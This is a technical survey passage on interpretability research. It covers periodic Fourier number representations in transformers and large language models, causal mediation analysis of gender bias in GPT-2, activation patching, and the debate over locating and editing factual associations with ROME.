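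They prove that roughly log n frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, with equal weights, then the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113 and a lead of one tenth, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance and six give at least a 90% chance. The modulo-113 transformer used five. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, which is consistent with the theorem.

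Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable lookup table learned about n/2 frequencies instead. Adding either a table or another hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, but the result does identify a feature of the transformer's design that leads it to use so few frequencies.

In arithmetic modulo 66, networks of every design favored frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which supports the comparison with the theorem. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not correspond to exact cosets, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike.

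The account is so general that almost any network that adds with several frequencies would count as an example, because a wave that peaks at the right answer is always positive on some set of numbers around it. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. At that level of description, clock and pizza are the same, but they could still calculate their waves differently. The extension to all groups is a conjecture that relies on Stander and colleagues' coset account for shuffles, which Wu and colleagues found to be incomplete. McCracken and colleagues did not test any groups in between.

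Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two networks and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons that share a frequency. If the network with ordinary attention had already added the angles, these inputs should form a circle. The inputs formed a filled disc in both networks, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

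An earlier experiment by McCracken and colleagues supports this. They replaced the input to each first-layer neuron with the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and in most settings the networks stayed fully accurate. Such a sum contains no products of waves, so those networks did not need attention to multiply waves. Learned attention can multiply them, however, as two heads of the modulo-113 adder do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not download that network. The two modulo-59 networks have discs of the same shape, so that shape does not explain why their logits depend so differently on the distance between a and b.

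## Periodic number representations in large language models

Fourier analysis shows periodic patterns in how large language models represent numbers, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. These patterns appear even though the models learn from ordinary text, where sums do not wrap around as they did for the transformer trained only to add modulo 113. In ordinary addition 60 + 60 is 120, but modulo 113 it is 7.

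### Why waves help in ordinary addition

The last digit of a sum wraps around after 9. For example, 6 + 9 = 15, so 36 + 59 ends in 5. A model can therefore add last digits by rotation, as the modulo-113 transformer does with its inputs, but on a circle with period 10, where numbers ten apart share a point. A circle with period 2 represents whether a number is even, and one with period 100 represents its last two digits.

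None of these circles can distinguish 95 from 195, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the answer's size. If the last digit is certain, an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

The shorter periods help to tell nearby numbers apart, which is also why the modulo-113 transformer needs several frequencies. On the period-100 circle, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the period-2 circle they are on opposite sides.

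### Removing fast and slow waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, to add numbers up to 260. The model reached 99.7% accuracy on new problems. They converted each layer's output into logits for the possible answers and applied the Fourier transform to those logits. The strongest high-frequency components had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

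They then removed either the fast waves or the slow ones (those with periods longer than about 10) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs seem to supply most of the size estimate, while attention contributes more to the last digit. Removing slow waves from the MLPs produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Removing fast waves from attention produced answers that were off by less than 6. The division is not strict, though, because removing fast waves from both the MLPs and attention did far more harm than removing them from attention alone.

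When the same design was trained on addition from scratch, it had no prominent fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54.0% from scratch but 100% in all five runs that started with a pretrained embedding. This suggests that the waves come from training on ordinary text and help with addition, although a pretrained embedding contains much besides waves that may also help.

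Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had not fine-tuned. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they could examine only the answers, and every error was a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for waves in those two models, because a person who forgets to carry a digit makes the same kind of error.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number's vector with nine functions: the number itself, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this formula traces a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it as the number grows.

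"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix through activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. The paper changes the first number in a sum, puts back the original number's vector or an approximation to it, and measures how much the logit of the original answer rises.

| What they put back | Rise in the logit |
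| --- | --- |
| The actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine functions | 7.21 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data. This is good evidence that GPT-J's addition depends on a periodic representation of its inputs. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it probably leaves out something about how GPT-J represents numbers.

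They also tested whether a plain number line would be enough. A line fitted the number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it solved fewer than 20% of the problems with small sums, while GPT-J solved over 80%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. The researchers described the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with wave formulas and set all other neurons to their averages. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs to the top 1%.

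However, they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. The clock and pizza algorithms both start from numbers on circles, so the evidence does not yet show which of them, if either, GPT-J uses. The helix for a + b also worked less well in Llama.

The periodic account explains GPT-J's most common mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The logits have a strong period of 10, so whatever raises the logit of the right answer also raises the logits of the answers 10 above and below it. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against missed carries as the cause.

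### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the same models differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four arithmetic operations. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce most of the model's performance on an operation. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of those answers. Others responded when an input was even or fell within some range.

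They could assign 91% of the important neurons to simple rules of this kind, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Accuracy started at 95%. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons, which are harder to interpret, and traced how the features affect one another. For 36 + 59, one path led from "near 36 plus near 60" to "near 92". Another led from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5", like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it instead described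 adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected under the lookup-table account. This test used Claude itself, not just the replacement model. However, the cases are selected, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

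Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier account as only a partial view, but it overlaps a good deal with their rule-based one. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows both a rule and a wave of period 2. The entry for 6 + 9 repeats every ten numbers in both inputs. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does not repeat, but it can contribute to the size estimate.

The descriptions are also at different levels. In the modulo-113 transformer, the rotation appears only in the summed outputs of many neurons, and each neuron alone has a periodic pattern that someone could take for a separate rule. Finding rules in single neurons therefore does not rule out an algorithm in the whole layer. The descriptions still differ on how much of the behaviour a few waves can explain.

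### Visible waves and useful waves

A language model could represent numbers as periodic waves without using those waves to compute. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. The count presumably has these waves because people write round numbers more often.

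Researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text and used linear probes to read each number's last digit from its embedding. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM scored at chance, even though its wave of period 10 was larger.

Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe for a remainder needs some wave of the matching period, but that even a very large wave does not guarantee that the probe will work. For example, suppose a network represented each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. This sum rises for ten numbers and then drops, so it has a strong wave of period 10. But 18, 27 and 36 would all become 9, so no probe could recover the last digit.

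They criticise both the modulo-113 study and the work on GPT-2-XL for inferring modular structure from the waves. This is a fair warning about relying on spectra alone, but both studies also removed waves and measured how much performance fell.

Llama 3.1 8B has a periodic representation of the months, arranged in a circle, but apparently does not use it for addition. It could find the month six months after August by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches) and never answered with a month.

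### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, perform most of that layer's addition. These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron pushes the residual stream in its own direction on a circle, and the pushes combine into a vector that points to the answer modulo the group's period.

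Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they were kept and all the other neurons in the layer's MLP were removed, accuracy was 86%. This is stronger evidence than the helix alone that a language model computes with periodic functions, because it shows that the model depends on specific neurons that write the answer in periodic form.

It also makes the two accounts more compatible, because each neuron alone looks like a rule, while the group computes a remainder. Removing just the two neurons for period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if those neurons separate odd answers from even ones.

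The 86% was measured with all the other layers intact, so it does not show that 28 neurons can add by themselves. Most of the lost accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, so the list probably omits some neurons with long periods. When Feucht and colleagues changed the waves directly to steer the model towards a different sum, they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, so other parts of the model may also influence the answer. It is still not fully clear how the neurons combine the two inputs in ordinary addition.

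### Longer numbers and carries

Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into groups of up to three digits. When it adds long numbers, each group in the answer is therefore the sum of the corresponding input groups and any carry, modulo 1000.

Fu and colleagues tested the effect by training transformers only on addition. Transformers that added numbers of up to nine digits learned periodic representations from which probes could read remainders almost perfectly. When all the sums were below 1,000, they never wrapped around, and the learned representations varied with the training method and the random starting weights.

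Carries are harder to explain with waves. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers, writing the answer one digit at a time. They found that states in the final layer are arranged by the digit the model is about to write and, within each digit, by the carry from the right. The carry appears to come from a continuous estimate. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column sums to 14 and the ones column to 11. The amount passed to the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

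An error in this estimate matters most near a whole number, because 0.98 and 1.02 lead to different carries. Wen and colleagues found that mistakes clustered between neighbouring digits, and that they could correct some of them by checking the estimate against the column's sum. GPT-J's errors on two-digit numbers did not come from carrying, so the periodic account may work best for short sums.

There is some evidence that the quality of the waves matters across models. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work by Štefánik and others in which models from different families had similar wave representations, and a model was more or less accurate depending on how closely its output matched those representations. But the models that researchers have studied most closely are small or old by current standards, so the percentages above may not apply to today's strongest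 models.

### Losses on leaving the toy task

Modular addition has an exact symmetry because its numbers wrap around. Ordinary numbers have no natural end, so the researcher must choose where to stop. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clear Fourier component with period 2 in GPT-J's representations of the first 360 numbers but not of the first 361, because the Fourier transform of an odd number of points has no component with a period of exactly 2. GPT-J also represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones, which breaks the symmetry that a rotation requires.

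Researchers could check the modulo-113 transformer on every possible input. They can also test a language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but they have no complete list of the other contexts where the same features may be active, such as citations, tables of costs and astronomical measurements.

The small transformer also only did addition, so removing everything outside its key frequencies did not hurt its performance. A language model needs most of its other components for other tasks. Even arithmetic operations share components. In Llama 3 8B, only about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. A neuron that contributes to addition may therefore have other roles too.

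## Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

Causal mediation analysis compares two inputs that lead to different outputs and measures how much of the difference passes through a chosen internal part, called the mediator. It does not require a repeated rule, as fixed-point analysis does, or a task that suits waves, as Fourier analysis does. Researchers developed the method to study causes and effects in people, where it depends on assumptions they cannot fully check. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to GPT-2 to find out which parts of the model contribute to its gender stereotypes.

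### Direct and indirect effects of a drug

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) considers a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin. If the manufacturer found a way to prevent the headaches, patients would take less aspirin, so the manufacturer would need to know how well the drug works without the indirect effect.

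Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already studied how to separate direct from indirect effects. The usual method was to adjust for the intermediate variable, for example by comparing treated and untreated patients who took the same amount of aspirin, but they showed that this can give biased answers. Pearl later took up their definitions and renamed the effects "natural", as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) recounts. The name fits because the mediator takes the value it would have had under one treatment or the other, instead of one the researcher picks for everyone.

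Let x be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 if not. Let m(x) be the amount of aspirin the patient then takes, and y(x, m) the patient's health. Pearl's definitions are

total effect = y(1, m(1)) − y(0, m(0))

natural direct effect = y(1, m(0)) − y(0, m(0))

natural indirect effect = y(0, m(1)) − y(0, m(0))

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Studies of people average these differences over many patients.

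Suppose m = 2x and y = 3x + 4m. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises m from 0 to 2. Now suppose the drug and the aspirin strengthen each other, which adds a term xm to y. The table shows y for every combination of x and m.

| x | m | y = 3x + 4m | y = 3x + 4m + xm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

Without the extra term, the direct effect is 3, the indirect effect is 8, and they add up to the total effect of 11. This happens in every linear system. With the extra term, the direct and indirect effects are still 3 and 8, but the total effect is 13. The missing 2 comes from the interaction between x and m, and neither path produces it alone. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it:

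y(1, m(1)) − y(0, m(1)) − y(1, m(0)) + y(0, m(0)) = 13 − 8 − 3 + 0 = 2

Interaction also makes the size of the indirect effect depend on the value at which we hold x. Raising m from 0 to 2 adds 8 to y if x stays at 0, but 10 if x stays at 1. Robins and Greenland called the first amount the pure indirect effect and the second the total indirect effect.

In an extreme case, the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein, and neither affects the disease without the other. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the drug works.

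### Why people are hard subjects

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary student, Bo, and a college preparation course. Bo would have high self-awareness and score 9 for college readiness after taking the course, but would have low self-awareness and score 4 without it. If Bo took the course but somehow kept the low self-awareness, the score would be 7. The direct effect is therefore 3 points, and the indirect effect, measured with the course in place, is 2.

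In a real study Bo either takes the course or doesn't, so researchers see the 9 or the 4. They can never observe the 7, because it combines taking the course with the self-awareness Bo would have had without it. Robins and Greenland showed that even a trial that gives each person both treatments in turn cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Also randomising a way of blocking the mediator does not help if the treatment and the mediator interact.

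Researchers therefore estimate the effects from groups of people. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four assumptions in Pearl's approach. Three of them require researchers to have measured the common causes of any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. For example, if sicker patients took more aspirin and recovered more slowly, aspirin would look harmful to anyone who had not measured how sick the patients were.

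The remaining assumption is that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the outcome a person would have under one treatment is unrelated to the value the mediator would have under the other. No experiment can test this directly, because nobody can be in both conditions at once. Naimi and colleagues (2014) review the resulting dispute over how to interpret natural effects.

An older method in psychology fits two regressions and multiplies two of their coefficients. In the linear example above, this gives 2 × 4 = 8, which is correct. But the method generally works only under strong conditions, including no interaction between the treatment and the mediator. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed articles with a mediation analysis in top psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 and found that fewer than 4% used the causal version.

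Neural networks remove most of these difficulties. A researcher can run the same network on both inputs, record the mediator each time, and then run it on one input with the mediator's value from the other, which is the combination nobody could observe in Bo. The input and the weights determine every activation, so there are no unmeasured common causes. Researchers can therefore compute the effect exactly for each prompt, and they need statistics only to generalise to prompts they have not tried.

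### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They measured bias as a ratio:

y = p(anti-stereotypical word) / p(stereotypical word)

A ratio of 1 means the model has no preference, and a ratio below 1 means it favours the stereotype. In the paper's worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y was about 0.14.

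They then replaced the profession with a word that has an explicit gender opposite to the stereotype. "Nurse" became "man", and "doctor" became "woman". After "The man said that", the probability of "he" was 31.5% and that of "she" was 2.4%, so y rose to 13.1. They expressed every effect as a proportional change, which in this case gives

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

For the indirect effect, the model processes the "nurse" prompt with the mediator set to its value from the "man" prompt. For the direct effect, the model processes the "man" prompt with the mediator held at its value from the "nurse" prompt.

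The total effect reflects both stereotyping and ordinary knowledge of the word "man". A model with no preference after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1, but its total effect would still be about 12 if it gave the same probabilities after "man" as GPT-2 does. Stereotypes contribute too, since the logarithm of the total effect had correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

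Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. Their mediators were the individual numbers in the model's representation of the profession word after each layer. They called these numbers neurons, but in the terms used for transformers above, these are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

The study of attention used a different kind of prompt, taken from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The bias measure is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the experiment changes the input by replacing "she" with "he". The mediators are each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.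 The experiment therefore tests which words a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them.

The table shows the average total effects in five versions of GPT-2 and in an untrained copy of one of them.

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters | Professions | Winobias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, with random weights | 117 million | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Distilled | 82 million | 130.86 | 0.12 |
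| Small | 117 million | 112.28 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 345 million | 115.95 | 0.77 |
| Large | 774 million | 96.86 | 0.75 |
| Extra-large | 1,558 million | 225.22 | 1.05 |

Training produced the effects, since the untrained model had almost none. On Winobias they mostly grew with model size, perhaps because larger models imitate their training text more accurately. The reported averages are somewhat inflated, because Vig and colleagues left out the examples with negative effects and the quarter of the remaining examples with the weakest effects. With all 160 examples included, the small model's average effect falls from 0.25 to 0.115, although larger models still tend to have larger effects.

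### How the effects were spread

A few of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2, mainly in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the others. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, one of the strongest heads attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, a second to the words after that person, and a third to the other person.

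The remaining 134 heads may still have effects. Many heads reduced the total, so a few strong ones could match it while the effects of the rest cancelled out. For example, if four heads had effects of 6, 4, −3 and −1, the strongest head alone would match the total of 6 because the other three cancel out.

The effects of individual neurons were strongest in the embedding and the first layer, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. In the small model, about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the full effect, and 57% of those were in the embedding and the first layer. The embedding matters partly because of how the experiment was designed. The two prompts differ in one word, so replacing that word's whole embedding turns one prompt into the other and must produce the full effect. The 4% figure might be different in another basis.

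Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently while neurons amplify one another. The sum of the heads' individual effects was within 11.3% of the effect of changing all heads at once. In the small model, the neurons' individual effects added up to only 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3.

The bias measure may explain much of this difference. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so changes that add up in the logits multiply in the ratio. Suppose each of ten neurons adds 0.454 to the logit difference. One neuron alone multiplies the ratio by about 1.57, which is an effect of 0.57, so the ten individual effects add up to 5.7. Together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 94, which is an effect of 93. They would appear to amplify one another even though their contributions to the logits only add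 up. The effects of attention were much smaller, and for small changes the effect nearly equals the change in the logit difference.

For attention, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in such a nonlinear model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain it with a limit on the size of the interaction:

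|interaction| ≤ (change in the mediator) × (change in what bypasses it) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

Replacing "she" with "he" changes the activations only slightly, so the first two factors are small.

Interactions can be large when the prompts differ more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and measured one attention head's effect on the difference between the names' logits. The effect was 2.58 when the rest of the model processed the altered prompt, but only 0.29 when it processed the original one. These values correspond to the 8 and the 10 in the worked example, but here the interaction is negative.

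Vig and colleagues found similar results for attention in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text one token at a time. The results were less consistent in BERT and related models, which have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. The total effect in the large version of BERT ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 on the same sentences, depending on the scoring method.

### Activation patching

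According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, the work on gender bias helped to make causal methods popular in interpretability. Most later studies measure only the indirect effect, using activation patching, the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark applied to GPT-J's additions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

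1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and store its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", the activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. In the earlier notation, the Colosseum prompt is x = 0, the Eiffel Tower prompt is x = 1, and the shift is y(0, m(1)) − y(0, m(0)). Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions to locate this information. For example, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses patching to study how language models handle program code with conflicting clues to its meaning.

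Replacing an activation is different from deleting it, which is what a lesion study does. Suppose the mediator has a constant part, so that m = 2x + 10, while y is still 3x + 4m. When x rises from 0 to 1, m rises from 10 to 12 and y rises from 40 to 51, a total effect of 11. If we keep x at 1 but replace m with its value from the other run, y falls by 8, which is the mediator's share of the total effect. If we delete the mediator by setting it to zero instead, y falls by 48, because deletion also removes the 40 that the mediator contributes to both runs.

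Deletion can also put the network in a state that no input would produce, and some of the damage may come from that. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that setting the activation to its average has the same problem, because there may be no input that produces the average. A patched value comes from a real run, but combining it with the rest of another run is still artificial. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends reserving the term "activation patching" for this kind of replacement, but some researchers also use it for deletions.

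Patching can miss components that deletion would reveal. Suppose a component signals that the next word should be the name of a city. Its activation would be much the same for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so patching it would change almost nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

### What the analyst still has to choose

A neural network meets the main structural conditions of mediation analysis regardless of how it was trained. The program fixes the order of computation, so the direction of causation between the mediator and the output is known. Researchers can set the mediator to an exact value, and anything else that changes does so only because of the mediator. They also choose both inputs, which defines the difference they are trying to explain.

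Choosing a mediator is harder. Mueller and colleagues describe the main options, including single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, and directions that combine many neurons. Testing a whole layer is easy but reveals little about how it works. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons, too many to test one by one. Directions may match meaningful concepts better than neurons do, but finding them requires an additional tool, such as a trained classifier or an autoencoder.

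The choice of outcome measure can also affect the results, as the comparison of ratios and logits shows. When Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three other measures, the effects were still concentrated in relatively few components and still tended to grow with model size.

How the inputs differ can change which components appear important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each of two versions of the indirect effect. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 in the small version of GPT-2. The prompts differed more in the task with two names, and the correlation was as low as 0.15 in the medium version.

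A well-chosen contrast can also separate two explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B completes patterns of random words. In the pattern ABA, the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

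In prompts shortened to one complete example, "red cup red, sky dog" follows ABA and "cup red red, dog sky" follows ABB, but the right answer to both is "sky". Suppose we patch an activation from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activation represents only the word "sky", the answer should stay the same. If it represents the instruction to repeat the second word, the answer should change to "dog".

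This test identified attention heads in the early and middle layers. Yang and colleagues also ran a test that kept the pattern but swapped the words in the unfinished example, and it identified heads in later layers. They propose that the early heads convert words into abstract variables (A or B), the middle heads predict the next variable, and the later heads retrieve the word it stands for. The heads' attention patterns largely agreed with this account.

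Patching showed that these heads can change the answer, but not that they are necessary. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of removing heads on a separate set of 20 prompts. For each of the three groups, removing the heads with the highest patching scores quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same result. Randomly chosen heads would have been a stricter control, since the lowest-scoring ones may do very little. The outputs of the early and middle heads retained some information about the specific words, so the model probably only approximates the proposed algorithm.

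## What mediation shows about factual recall, and what it does not

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt does not contain it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used mediation analysis to locate where GPT-2 XL does this, then changed facts the model recalled by editing the weights there. Other researchers soon disputed whether the mediation results justified editing at that location.

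### Tracing a fact

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching that uses a damaged version of the prompt instead of a second prompt. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("Space Needle"), which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. Then they restore one activation at a time to its value from the undamaged run and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

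The recovery is the indirect effect of that activation. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%, and noise lowered it to 8.5%. The table shows the largest average recoveries.

| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Recovery in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One residual-stream vector | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
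| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The effect at the end of the prompt was unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction there, but the effect at the last token of the subject was new. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered only 1.6 points, so the MLPs seemed to matter most.

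Meng and colleagues supported this with a further test, in which they froze the MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring the state in an early layer then had little effect, while restoring it in a later layer still worked. The MLPs between those layers therefore do something necessary for recall. Freezing attention produced no such difference.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This describes the average across facts, and individual facts can differ. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for some facts no token stood out.

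### Editing a fact

To test the conclusion, they treated the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory. The neurons' activations for a subject form a key k, and the matrix W turns the key into a value Wk. To store a new value v, one can use

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, and any key at right angles to k gives the same value as before. The full method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), also corrects for overlap between real keys.

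After each of 7,500 ROME edits that inserted a false fact, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits made in the middle layers, close to where the traces had peaked, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

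### The dispute over editing

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at the layers where that fact has a strong trace. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. Many of the facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, but edits within that range still worked.

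The correlation between a fact's trace and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the traces raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation presumably came from that one layer, leaving little for the traces to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet the traces added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even when they made editing as similar to tracing as possible, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject,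 it was better to ignore the traces and always edit an early or middle layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest one possible reason an edit can succeed at a layer that does not seem to hold the fact. Many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit at another layer can override what those layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the layer held it before the edit.

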